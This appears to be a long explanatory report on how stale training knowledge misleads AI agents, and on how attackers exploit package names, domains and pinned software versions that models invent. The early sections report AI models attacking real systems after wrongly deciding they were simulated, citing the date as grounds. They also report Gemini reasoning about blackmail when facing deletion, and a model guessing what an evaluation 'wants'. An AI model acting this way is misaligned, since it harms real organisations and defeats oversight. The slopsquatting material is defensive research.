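Another experiment avoids part of this problem by asking the question during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later the figure was about 15%, and by the time of publication it was near zero. The prompt and the cutoff stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain the fall. The model also acknowledged possible harm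 more often when the researchers described the question as private, in 27% of cases compared with 13% otherwise.

The researchers then edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to settle on the package, adding signs that the network was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. When the model continued from there, the share of continuations in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

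Bluntly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it then looked for a simulated way to publish. A reminder to stay within the task worked 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns had followed it, so the model seems to have carried on largely because it had already started.

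If the date had been the main obstacle, evidence that changed how the model described its surroundings should also have changed its actions. Staleness gave the model an argument for continuing, but these experiments suggest that it would often have continued anyway. They don't show how much the date contributed, because the added evidence combined several kinds of realistic detail. Correcting only the date would have been a cleaner test.

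The other incidents in Anthropic's review make staleness look even less important. An internal research model of similar ability did use the date argument, raising the possibility that it was inside a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the internet. But a correct sense of the date would not have prevented two of the attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had recognised as real. When the researchers questioned it at points during the attack, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems without ever describing them as simulated.

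The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access switched on deliberately rather than by mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

Training may also explain the mistake, because developers train agents largely in simulated environments, where the guess "this is a simulation" is usually right. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by claiming the website or application was fake in about 0.025% of its trial-and-error training episodes. The company had also left out some exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible, which it now considers a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the released model had a median score of 4, and a version trained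 on a broader set of these exercises had a median of 2. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

Anthropic's newer models behave better in reconstructions of the incident, but not reliably. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. That statement is true in a reconstruction, so these results can't show what the models would do if it were false. The date argument appeared again in Anthropic's tests for biased reasoning. One model saw a stated date of 1 August 2026 and reasoned that "reality" was 2025 and that certificates on the real internet would carry 2025 dates.

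### Why a later date does not point to a simulation

The argument from the date can be tested with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Let *S* mean that the surroundings are simulated, *R* that they are real, and *E* that the date shown is later than the model's cutoff. In terms of odds,

*P*(*S* | *E*) / *P*(*R* | *E*) = [*P*(*E* | *S*) / *P*(*E* | *R*)] × [*P*(*S*) / *P*(*R*)].

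Nobody can use a model before its training data ends, so unless the clock is wrong, real use always shows a date after the cutoff, and *P*(*E* | *R*) = 1. Simulations can show a date before or after the cutoff, so *P*(*E* | *S*) is at most 1. The ratio *P*(*E* | *S*) / *P*(*E* | *R*) therefore can't exceed 1, so a date after the cutoff can lower the odds of a simulation or leave them unchanged, but never raise them.

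Suppose a model starts with a 20% probability that its surroundings are simulated, and that 70% of simulations show a date after the cutoff. On seeing such a date, it should arrive at

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.94 ≈ 15%.

A model that mistakes its cutoff for the present badly underestimates *P*(*E* | *R*), so it treats weak evidence for reality as strong evidence for a simulation. If it thinks a later date has only a 1% chance of appearing in the real world, the same calculation puts the probability of a simulation at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.008), or about 95%.

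Mythos 5 had good reason to start with a probability of simulation much higher than 20%, because its prompt described the environment as a simulation. If it started at 95%, the date should have lowered that only to about 93%. Any further drop would have had to come from other evidence. If each further tool output were 1.5 times as likely to come from a real network as from a simulated one, ten independent outputs would lower the probability from 93% to about 19%. The true drop would be smaller, because a good replica would imitate many details at once, so the outputs aren't fully independent. But the run lasted almost 1,900 actions, which gave Mythos 5 far more than ten outputs to consider.

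The same reasoning applies to a missing memory. If someone reports an event from after the cutoff, a model will have no memory of it whether or not it happened. The probability of having no memory is 1 in either case, so the missing memory is not evidence for or against the report. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture makes sense only as an answer about the period its training data covers. A surprising report may still deserve doubt, depending on who makes it and what is at stake.

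The formula shows that a date can't favour a simulation merely by being later than the cutoff, but a particular date still might. For example, a date ten years after the cutoff may favour a simulation because few agents will still be in service by then, whereas a tester can type in any date. Two contradictory dates can also be informative. The table starts from 20% each time, and its other percentages are invented for illustration.

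| What the model sees | Chance if real | Chance if simulated | Probability of a simulation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date after the cutoff | 100% | 70% | 15% |
| A date ten years after the cutoff | 0.01% | 1% | 96% |
| Two conflicting dates | 2% | 30% | 79% |

In September 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, complained in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* that OpenAI had begun to supply GPT-5 models with the real date. The company's test gave the date as 10 August 2026, while OpenAI's system gave 17 September 2025. gpt-5-mini noticed the conflict and considered asking whether to simulate a start on the 2026 date. In other traces it reasoned about the rules of the simulation, such as a daily fee deducted automatically. The model was right that it was in a simulation, and it had better grounds than Mythos 5, since ordinary use seldom produces two dates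 eleven months apart.

A commenter on that post points out that the date can also be evidence of real use, because a deployed model with internet access can work out what day it is and conclude that its testing is probably over. This agrees with the formula if the date comes from sources an outsider can't easily forge. Anyone who writes an email or a web page can put a false date in it, so a conflict between that date and the system clock may only mean that the author made a mistake or wanted to cause confusion.

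### What an adversary gains when a model rejects a true warning

No attacker caused the errors in the Gemini and Maduro cases, and Mythos 5 misled itself. The argument below is therefore about how someone could exploit such errors.

A warning about a new danger is likely to be missing from a model's memory. On 20 October 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported on his weblog that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates from the certificate authority eMudhra had been compromised. An intermediate certificate lets its holder issue certificates for individual websites, and software from Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple, as well as Google's Chrome, trusted these eight. Whoever has the keys could therefore impersonate a bank's website convincingly. Programs that carry their own list of trusted certificates need an update.

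Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both have cutoffs before October 2026, so their training data can't include this. If an agent maintaining a company's servers judges the warning to be invented and leaves the old list in place, the thief can go on impersonating websites to those servers without having done anything to the agent. One of the corrected lists has the version number 2026.10.19, and a model that assumes it is still 2025 might treat that as a sign that the list is fake.

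The agent would have reason to be cautious, because fraudsters also send urgent messages telling people to replace their security files, and an agent that believed every such message would be easy to attack. But a model that rejects warnings because they describe something new will reject true ones as well as false ones. It may also discourage people from acting on a true warning. An employee who has heard that a supplier's email account was hijacked might ask an assistant about it, receive the sort of answer Perplexity gave about Maduro, and approve the payment.

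Models don't always respond this way. In a March post, Willison (2026) describes how Claude helped a developer investigate a suspicious release of LiteLLM, a Python package. Claude downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated container, found the malicious code and urged the developer to report it at once. Claude didn't need to know about the attack already, because the evidence was in the file.

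### What an adversary gains when a model thinks nothing is real

The opposite error may be more useful to an attacker. Much of a model's training against causing harm concerns harm to people, and that training may not restrain a model that judges that no people are involved.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini in three sets of fictional scenarios that tempt a model to falsify data, cheat or commit blackmail. They used another language model to sort Gemini's reasoning by what Gemini thought the situation was. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, but more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation. In one scenario, where an AI facing deletion learns that an executive is having an affair, Gemini described blackmail in its reasoning as the "solution" to the puzzle.

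The researchers caution that this is a correlation. Gemini's belief that it was solving a puzzle may not have caused its bad behavior, and the belief was partly right, since the scenarios were fictional. But if the link is causal, an attacker would benefit from presenting a real target as a training exercise. An agent convinced that it is in a test might become more careful or less, depending on what it thinks the test is for.

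Anthropic's experiments suggest that small details might be enough to make a model mistake a real environment for a fake one. Its internal research model had stopped attacking a company after recognising the company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of cases. It never did so when the researchers replaced the real name with a fictitious one or made other identifying details look fake. It always stopped when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the environment was real, and never when the sentence stated that it was simulated. An outsider can't normally write in a model's reasoning, but anyone can choose the names and dates on a web page. The method would not work on every model. Mythos 5 acted about as often when the researchers added signs of fakery as when they added signs of reality.

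More recent models may suspect a simulation less often. *SayDo* (November 2026), a benchmark that tests the safety of models in conversation and in control of robots, checked their visible reasoning for such suspicion during hazardous tasks. Models suspected an evaluation in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes in which they acted and saw the results. Most of these suspicions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 showed none, although the researchers could see only summaries of its reasoning. The models seldom remarked that their surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images did not look like photographs.

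DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected an evaluation and in 39% of the others. Gemini also behaved more safely when it took the scenario for a safety test, but less safely when it took it for a puzzle. Even so, in one episode a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response, then guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with the pour.

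## Invented and abandoned names that an attacker can register

The package that Claude Mythos 5 published in 2026 reached real computers because PyPI lets anyone register an unused name. A human attacker can also register one, and can find suitable names by asking a language model for code.

The model invents some of these names, as in package hallucination. Registering an invented package name to reach the people who install it is called slopsquatting. Other names are dangling references, which were in use during training but have since been abandoned. Only the abandoned names are stale. An invented name was already wrong when training ended, so newer training data may not prevent it.

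Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025. It combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspelled versions of popular names. Andrew Nesbitt recounts in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) that he and Larson were discussing registries' logs of failed requests at the time. These logs show which missing packages people try to install, and therefore which names an attacker would most want to register.

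### How often models invent packages

The standard measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which Joseph Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the recommended packages existed. 19.7% did not, which came to 205,474 different names. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, according to the conference version of *We Have a Package for You!*

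In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same 39,969 prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. About half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. Churilov collected the answers in April and checked the package names in them against PyPI and npm, the JavaScript registry, in November. Someone might have registered some of the names between those dates, so Churilov compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer.

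| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

(GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for 31.5% of prompts, which lowers its figure in the last column.)

GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study, had a rate of 3.59%, and none of these five improved on it. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, did about as well as the commercial models. All five now have successors, and Churilov tested them without search tools, which agents often have.

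How often models invent package names depends heavily on the question. The five models Churilov tested invented 2% to 3% of packages on the Stack Overflow questions and about 5% on the model-written ones. When Li and Gao asked GPT-4o-mini ordinary programming questions, 8.36% of the Python packages it named did not exist, but the figure rose to 37.09% when they explicitly asked it to provide a package. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) reports a rate near zero on 189 realistic tasks that called for mainstream libraries.

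Counting errors have also inflated some published rates. A Python program may import a package under a different name from the one in the registry. Churilov's earlier figures wrongly counted many such imports as invented names, and the corrected rates are about a fifth lower. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting modules that come with Python as missing packages could raise the rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Some names that are wrong are also no use to an attacker. PHP packages are named in the form vendor/package, and GPT-4o-mini often gave only part of the name, which isn't valid and so can't be registered.

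### Domains, accounts and build plugins

Li and Gao also used their tool, SSCGuard, to examine other kinds of names. The table gives the range across the four models they tested: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3.1.

| What the model writes | What the attacker claims | What the victim runs | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command to install a missing package | The package name | The package's code | 33–53% of packages |
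| A link to a script on an unowned domain | The domain | The script, in visitors' browsers | 1.7–3.4% of domains |
| A link to code under a missing GitHub account | The account name | Code from that account | 5.8–18.0% of accounts |
| A build file with a missing plugin | The plugin's account name | The plugin, on the build server | 70–96% of plugins |
| A build file with a plugin's former address | The old account name | A replacement plugin, on the build server | 0.4–0.6% of plugins |

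The package figures are higher than in the other studies partly because half of the prompts explicitly asked for packages.

To test domains, SSCGuard requested every link in the generated code and, if the server could not be reached, checked with the registrar GoDaddy whether the domain was available. This test doesn't separate invented domains from expired ones, so the rate covers both. At least one was a true dangling reference. GPT-4o-mini linked to the former website of caman, a JavaScript package that still had 433 downloads a week, and the domain had expired and was for sale.

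A link can also be dangerous when a trustworthy party controls its domain. Content delivery networks such as jsDelivr and UNPKG serve files from npm packages directly to web pages. Li and Gao found between 24 and 200 invented packages per model in such links. Once an attacker publishes a package under the invented name, the network fetches it and serves its files to every page with the link, even if nobody installs the package.

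Wrong domains are a danger outside programming too. A chatbot asked for a bank's login page might give a plausible address that the bank never owned, or one it dropped after a merger. Whoever registers that address can copy the bank's login page there and collect passwords, and an agent paying a bill might enter the password itself. Li and Gao's rates cover links in code, so they don't show how often chatbots make this mistake. Models probably do better with famous brands, whose addresses appear throughout their training data, than with small credit unions.

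GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, also lets people claim unused account names. Its GitHub Actions service builds and tests a project's code automatically, using plugins that a configuration file lists by account, repository and version. The service downloads and runs each listed plugin. By registering one account, an attacker can exploit many mistaken recommendations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, recommended 26 different plugins under a single account that did not exist. Most of the plugins the models suggested could not be found, but an attacker could register only 15% to 35% of the accounts behind them.

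A developer is likely to notice a missing plugin because the build fails at once, but may not notice one that has moved. When the owner of a GitHub account renames it, GitHub forwards requests from the old address to the new one, and the old name may become available. Build files with the old address keep working, so nobody has a reason to correct them. In redirection hijacking, an attacker registers the old account name and publishes a plugin under the same repository name. The forwarding then stops, and those builds run the attacker's plugin.

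A model can easily spread such addresses because it learned them when they were correct and continues to write them after the move. The attack is possible in principle, but Li and Gao found only a few redirected plugins in the models' answers, and an attacker could not have taken over any of them at the time because someone still held each old account.

### Which names keep coming back

An attacker benefits from registering an invented name only if models produce it again. Socket, a software security company, describes a follow-up experiment in which Spracklen's team took 500 prompts that had led to invented packages and ran each one ten more times. The models repeated 43% of the invented names in all ten runs. An attacker can therefore find many of the useful names by repeating prompts and keeping the names that appear every time.

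Older models shared fewer invented names. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct names came from only one model. Li and Gao found an average overlap of 0.62% for packages, 0.70% for domains and 0.98% for GitHub accounts, though the overlap for packages was 6% between the two GPT models and 11% between the two Llama models. In Churilov's newer group, pairs of models shared an average of 22% of the names either had invented. The highest figure was 34%, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The studies differ in their prompts and methods, so they don't establish that models are increasingly inventing the same names.

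All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363). On average, each appeared 26 times in roughly 200,000 answers. If agents carried out a million similar tasks, they would mention each name about 130 times on average. An attacker can register many names for free. Churilov's search for names cost about $1,160 in model usage fees.

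Models from different companies probably make the same mistakes because they learn from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name. Models also apply naming patterns to packages that don't follow them. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model asked to install Google's Protocol Buffers may write "google-protobuf" because Python programs import it as "google.protobuf". More than half of the 104 shared names differ by a single character from the name of a registered package. Other invented names are easy to guess from the task. In Li and Gao's study, between 5% and 11% of the invented package names were words from the question.

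Outsiders can't register some of these names. Four of the 104 belong to a section of npm that another organisation controls. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the more than a hundred names on an earlier list open to registration.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

In the best-known case, a security researcher registered *huggingface-cli*, a package name that models often invented, and uploaded an empty package. According to *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026), the package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and a major technology company's open-source project included it in its installation instructions. Download counts can overstate the number of people at risk because they can include automatic scanners, like the ones that installed Mythos 5's package. The installation instructions are better evidence because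 someone wrote them and others would follow them. The empty package harmed nobody, but a malicious one could have spread in the same way.

Churilov found that other people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. One of these packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so an owner isn't necessarily an attacker. The malware also doesn't show that its publisher got the name from a model, or that anyone installed it.

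The list of names that all five models invented was public from 30 April to 7 November 2026 because someone had uploaded it to the project's repository by mistake. This let Churilov test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. He compared names on the list with unpublished names that four of the five models had invented, matched for length and frequency. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The comparison is too small to be conclusive. If about 1% of such names are normally registered, the study could reliably detect an effect only if publication raised that to more than 10%.

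The five models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. On npm, 13 of these names now lead to harmless placeholders that the registry controls. The other ten had disappeared from PyPI. Another 15 npm names belonged to packages that had been withdrawn, nearly all of them before Churilov asked the models. Since these packages once existed, the models may have been recalling them. A check that reports only "not found" would not distinguish an abandoned name from an invented one.

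### Keeping invented names out of the answer

One approach is to ask the model to check itself. In Li and Gao's Chain-of-Confirmation, the model lists the packages in its code, answers yes or no to whether each one exists, and rewrites the code using only those it has confirmed. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the share of invented packages from about 7.5% to 3.6%, but it also reduced the number of real packages from 1,779 to 1,512. Telling the model to avoid recommending packages reduced the number of real ones to 763, and 5.7% of its packages were still invented.

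Asking a model to confirm that a package exists relies on the same memory that produced the name. This check may catch a name the model made up, but if a package existed during training and has since disappeared, an answer that matches the model's memory will be that it still exists.

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences on eight small open models, using 4,000 tasks in four programming languages. With no defence, an average of 29.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. Giving the models entries retrieved from the package registry reduced this to 18.1%, the lowest average of any defence. With retrieval, the rate fell most for Ruby and Rust, by more than 20 percentage points each, but rose by 12.7 points for JavaScript. The researchers suspect a problem with the npm index or the way the system searched it. A simpler method, always choosing the most probable next token, reduced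 the average only to 25.6%, but performed best when the researchers also considered whether the packages suited the task.

Models invented far more packages when the prompt contained a false name. When told to install a package that did not exist, Mistral 7B invented between 47% and 77% of its packages, depending on the language, compared with 8% to 25% on ordinary prompts. An agent faces the same situation when it reads installation instructions that name a nonexistent package. Retrieval or self-correction gave the lowest rate of invented packages in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the rate often stayed above 40%.

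Developers can also retrain the model to invent fewer package names. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had a model write code and compared the packages it named with PyPI's list. They then trained it to make the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely. When a prompt no longer produced invented names, the model reworded it and the process continued. On 40 prompts kept out of training, a model with 7 billion parameters went from 21.2% invented names to 2.6% without losing coding ability overall. A model with 16 billion went from 27.8% to 6.1%, but its average coding score fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. An attacker could exploit this method by registering an invented name before the training. PyPI would then list the name as real, and the training would make the model more likely to recommend it.

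PackMonitor, the system that Liu and colleagues built, blocks invented names while the model is writing. It monitors the output for an installation command and does nothing until one appears. At each step within a package name, the model gives every possible next token *v* a score *ℓ*(*v*), and PackMonitor changes the scores as follows:

*ℓ*′(*v*) = *ℓ*(*v*) if adding *v* can still lead to a name on the list, and −∞ otherwise.

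A score of −∞ means a probability of zero. If the list contained only *numpy*, *numba* and *pandas*, a model that had written "num" could continue with "py" or "ba" but not with "eric". The real list had 706,618 PyPI names, which the researchers compiled in advance into a form the program can search quickly.

No invented names got through in any of the tests on five small open models. Answers took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long, and scores on a standard coding test did not change. An earlier attempt to retrain DeepSeek-Coder reduced its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on the same test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

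The tests of PackMonitor covered only Python installation commands in chat. An agent can also add packages through project files and build configurations, which PackMonitor does not yet monitor. PackMonitor also requires control over how the model chooses tokens, so a customer who uses a closed model over the internet would probably have to wait for the model's developer to offer it.

Even with a rate of zero, the model can choose the wrong package. In the example above, a model that was about to write "numeric" must write *numpy* or *numba* instead, even if neither suits the task. With hundreds of thousands of names on the list, the nearest permitted one could be an obscure package that nobody has examined, or even a malicious one.

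### Why checking that a name exists comes too late

For an agent that installs packages immediately, checking that a package name exists does little to protect against invented names. If nobody has registered the name, the installation would fail even without the check, and if an attacker has registered it, the name passes the check and the installation succeeds.

Checking that a name exists is more useful when the agent writes something for later use. If an agent puts an unclaimed name into a project's installation instructions, an attacker could have years to register it, and a check at the time of writing would prevent that. The check would not help with a plugin that has moved, because the old address works both before and after an attacker takes it over.

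PackMonitor has the same limitation because its guarantee depends on which packages are on its list. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the list regularly, but an update would also add any malicious package that had appeared since the last one. Keeping an old list would exclude packages that attackers registered after studying a new model's mistakes, but it would also exclude every legitimate new package and still include names that their owners had since abandoned.

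Checking when the present owner acquired the name is more informative. Suppose a model with a June 2026 cutoff names a package without looking anything up, and the registry lists the package's first version as published that September. The package can't have been in the model's training data, so either the name matches by coincidence or someone registered it because models produce it. A domain registered after the cutoff is similarly suspicious, because the training data may describe a previous owner's site. This test catches some abandoned names as well as invented ones, but an attacker can evade it by registering a name before the cutoff or buying an existing account. It is also of little use for a name that the agent found in a current document, since that name may be new for good reasons.

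Hillah and colleagues built a detector that uses such information. If a package is missing from PyPI, the detector initially puts the probability of a bad name at 98%. If the package exists but is less than 180 days old and lists no author, the initial estimate is 30%. This figure is an engineering judgement rather than a measurement, and it is weighted as if the researchers had already seen ten such packages, three of them bad. The estimate changes as people review real cases, so one false alarm would lower it to 3/11, or about 27%.

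The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six models, some from prompts that deliberately asked for obscure or invented libraries. The extra information produced ten warnings that a simple existence check would have missed. All ten concerned the same two packages, and the researchers did not establish that either was malicious. New projects by honest programmers often look much like these packages. A person can investigate a package that seems 30% likely to be malicious, but an unattended agent has to either block many harmless packages or install some suspicious ones.

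*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that avoids this choice by retrying when its detector flags a package. The agent asks the model for another answer with more randomness, and after several failures it passes the task to a different model. Switching helps only if the new model doesn't repeat the mistake, and it may well suggest the same package if the name is one of the 104 that all five of Churilov's models invented.

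## Old software versions with known flaws

A package with the right name and owner can still be unsafe because of its version. Developers often "pin" a package by naming the exact release their code should use. Pinning makes a program behave the same way on every computer, but it also keeps out later fixes until someone changes the version number.

In an example from *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model was given a task that needed *cryptography*, a Python package for encrypting data. It wrote plausible code and a comment naming version 41.0.3. That version installs from PyPI without an error, but it has seven CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws). Because the flaws are in the library, a reviewer could read every line the model wrote, or run it and get the right result, without noticing them. To find them, someone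 has to compare the version number with the catalogue.

A CVE doesn't always give an attacker a way in. For example, a flaw that lets a malformed certificate crash a program can't be used against a program that never opens certificates. But an attacker who exploits a known flaw doesn't have to register a name or publish a package, and the CVE catalogue describes the flaw. Software versions are also often visible from outside. Li and Gao note that anyone who visits a website can check whether it uses a flawed version of a JavaScript library, and they cite a study in which 37% of websites did. That figure covers websites in general, whether or not a model helped to write them.

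### The versions that ten models chose

Wang and colleagues built PinTrace, a set of 1,000 programming questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. They tested ten models on them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in two modes. In "inline" mode, the model had to write a version number in a comment beside each library it imported. In "explicit" mode, it had to supply a requirements.txt file, where Python projects list the packages they need. The researchers then looked up each version in a database of flaws as it stood in February 2026.

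How often models named a version depended heavily on the format. GPT-5.4 named one for 95% of library uses in inline mode and 6% in explicit mode. Across the ten models, the rate ranged from 27% to 95% in inline mode and from 6% to 59% in explicit mode.

In inline mode, 36.70% to 55.70% of tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one version with a known CVE. Most of the vulnerable versions (63% to 75%, depending on the model) had a flaw rated high or critical.

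These rates are higher than they would be for a typical project, because the researchers used only libraries with at least one recorded CVE. When a model named no version, the researchers also counted the flaws in the newest release. This is why 28% of GPT-5.4's tasks count as exposed in explicit mode, although it named so few versions. Its inline figure of 46% comes almost entirely from versions it chose itself.

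Many of the chosen versions also failed to install or didn't match the code. In between 8% and 26% of inline tasks, a vulnerable version installed and passed an automated check of its compatibility with the code. These cases are most like the *cryptography* example, because nothing prompts anyone to check the version again.

The models tended to choose the same releases. For *requests*, a popular package for fetching web pages, 75% of the version numbers they gave were 2.31.0, although PyPI has more than fifty versions. At least nine of the ten models named that release, which has known flaws. An attacker who prepares to exploit those flaws can therefore expect to find the release in code from most of the models, and a customer who switches to another company's model gains little protection.

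The top entry in the study's list of shared choices, the web framework release Django 6.0.1, is probably an artefact. The study counts 400 uses of it across all ten models. But Django 6.0.1 came out in January 2026, after GPT-5.4's cutoff, and the researchers report that GPT-5.4 never named a version newer than its cutoff. In most of the 400 cases, the researchers probably filled in the newest release themselves.

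### Flaws that were public before the cutoff

The versions that models named were already old at the models' knowledge cutoffs. The median release date was 9 to 31 months before the cutoff, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is August 2025, the gap was about 16 months. Someone using that model in December 2026 would therefore get versions with a median age of about 32 months, only half of which comes from the time since the cutoff.

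The two ends of the range are less certain because those cutoffs come from the models' own answers. Kimi K2.5's answer was April 2024, which gives the 9-month gap, but its output also included 95 versions released after that date. Wang and colleagues think it generated these by continuing the sequence of version numbers. Its training data may also run past April 2024, in which case the gap is longer than 9 months.

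The researchers then checked when each flaw had become public. For every model, most of the distinct CVEs in its chosen versions were public before its cutoff, from 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 91% for Qwen3.5, so a later cutoff alone would not remove the problem. Qwen3.5 has the latest cutoff of the ten models (January 2026, self-reported), and 50.4% of its inline tasks were exposed, compared with 51.7% for Qwen3-235B, an earlier model from the same company with a cutoff about a year older.

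The 72% to 91% figures are shares of distinct CVEs, not of tasks. A flaw in *requests* 2.31.0 counts once, however many tasks use that version, so the figures don't show how many tasks would have been safe if the models had used all the information public at the time.

Wang and colleagues think this happens because old text outweighs recent text in training, as it did with Wikipedia articles. Older releases appear in far more documentation and project files than new ones. The security notice for a flaw may be a single page that gives the affected versions as a range, such as "all releases before 42". To use it, a model must connect that range with thousands of installation lines that recommend 41.0.3 and don't mention a flaw.

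The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers didn't count how often each version appears in the models' training data. The age of the questions may also have contributed, since three quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022 and a model may choose an old version to suit the old code in a question. Removing signs of age from the tasks would help separate the two causes.

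### Instructions, version lists and retrieval

Wang and colleagues tested three remedies in inline mode. The first was an instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs. The second was a list of each library's newest release without a known CVE, or the release with the fewest if every release had one. The third combined that list with retrieved descriptions of up to twenty functions from the chosen releases. The table shows the share of tasks with a vulnerable version for six of the ten models.

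| Model | No remedy | Safety instruction | Version list | List and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 26.6% |

The instruction never reduced exposure by more than 2.2 percentage points, and exposure rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The version list reduced exposure for every model. Some exposure remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release without known flaws, and because models added libraries that weren't on the list.

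The list also made the code more likely to work. On a second set of tasks, the share of code that installed and passed the compatibility check rose from 16–77% to 79–92%.

Retrieval added little, but it supplied descriptions of functions and no security notices. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether an agent would benefit from looking up flaws. The researchers had already looked up flaws to make the version list.

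### Deprecated interfaces

When library maintainers plan to remove a function, they usually mark it as deprecated and recommend a replacement, but models go on using the old function. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 predicted were deprecated.

Often the only harm is that a program stops working after an update removes a function it calls. This becomes a security problem if the maintainers removed the function because it was unsafe, or if someone keeps an old, flawed release installed because the code won't run on a newer one.

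Training data is again a likely cause, since it mixes old and new ways of using a library. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the old ways from three small coding models through "unlearning", which adjusts a model's weights to make a particular output less likely. The best of eight methods suppressed most deprecated calls with fairly little damage to other abilities. Functions deprecated after a model's cutoff were considerably harder to remove than those deprecated before it, possibly because the training data already contained replacements for the earlier group, which the models could write instead.

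Telling a model about a change helps, but not reliably. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven older or smaller models descriptions of 270 changes to Python libraries. Given only a short description, the models wrote programs that at least partly adopted the change in about 75% of cases, and 42.55% of those programs ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Asking the models to reason about the change or check their work added about 11 percentage points.

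### Agents that install and test as they go

The models in PinTrace answered once, without tools, and Wang and colleagues make no claims about agents. An agent that runs its code would notice many of the failures they recorded. When Wang and colleagues replaced versions that wouldn't install with releases up to three places earlier or later, installation succeeded in 17% to 55% of cases. An agent can make the same kind of repair after reading the error message. But a vulnerable version that works produces no error, so this testing doesn't remove it.

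Agents can also avoid relying on memory, depending largely on the tools they have. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave 60 tasks that didn't mention any package to two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent attempted every task three times. For attempts that used the expected package, the table shows how often each agent chose something other than the newest release.

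| Where the package comes from | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
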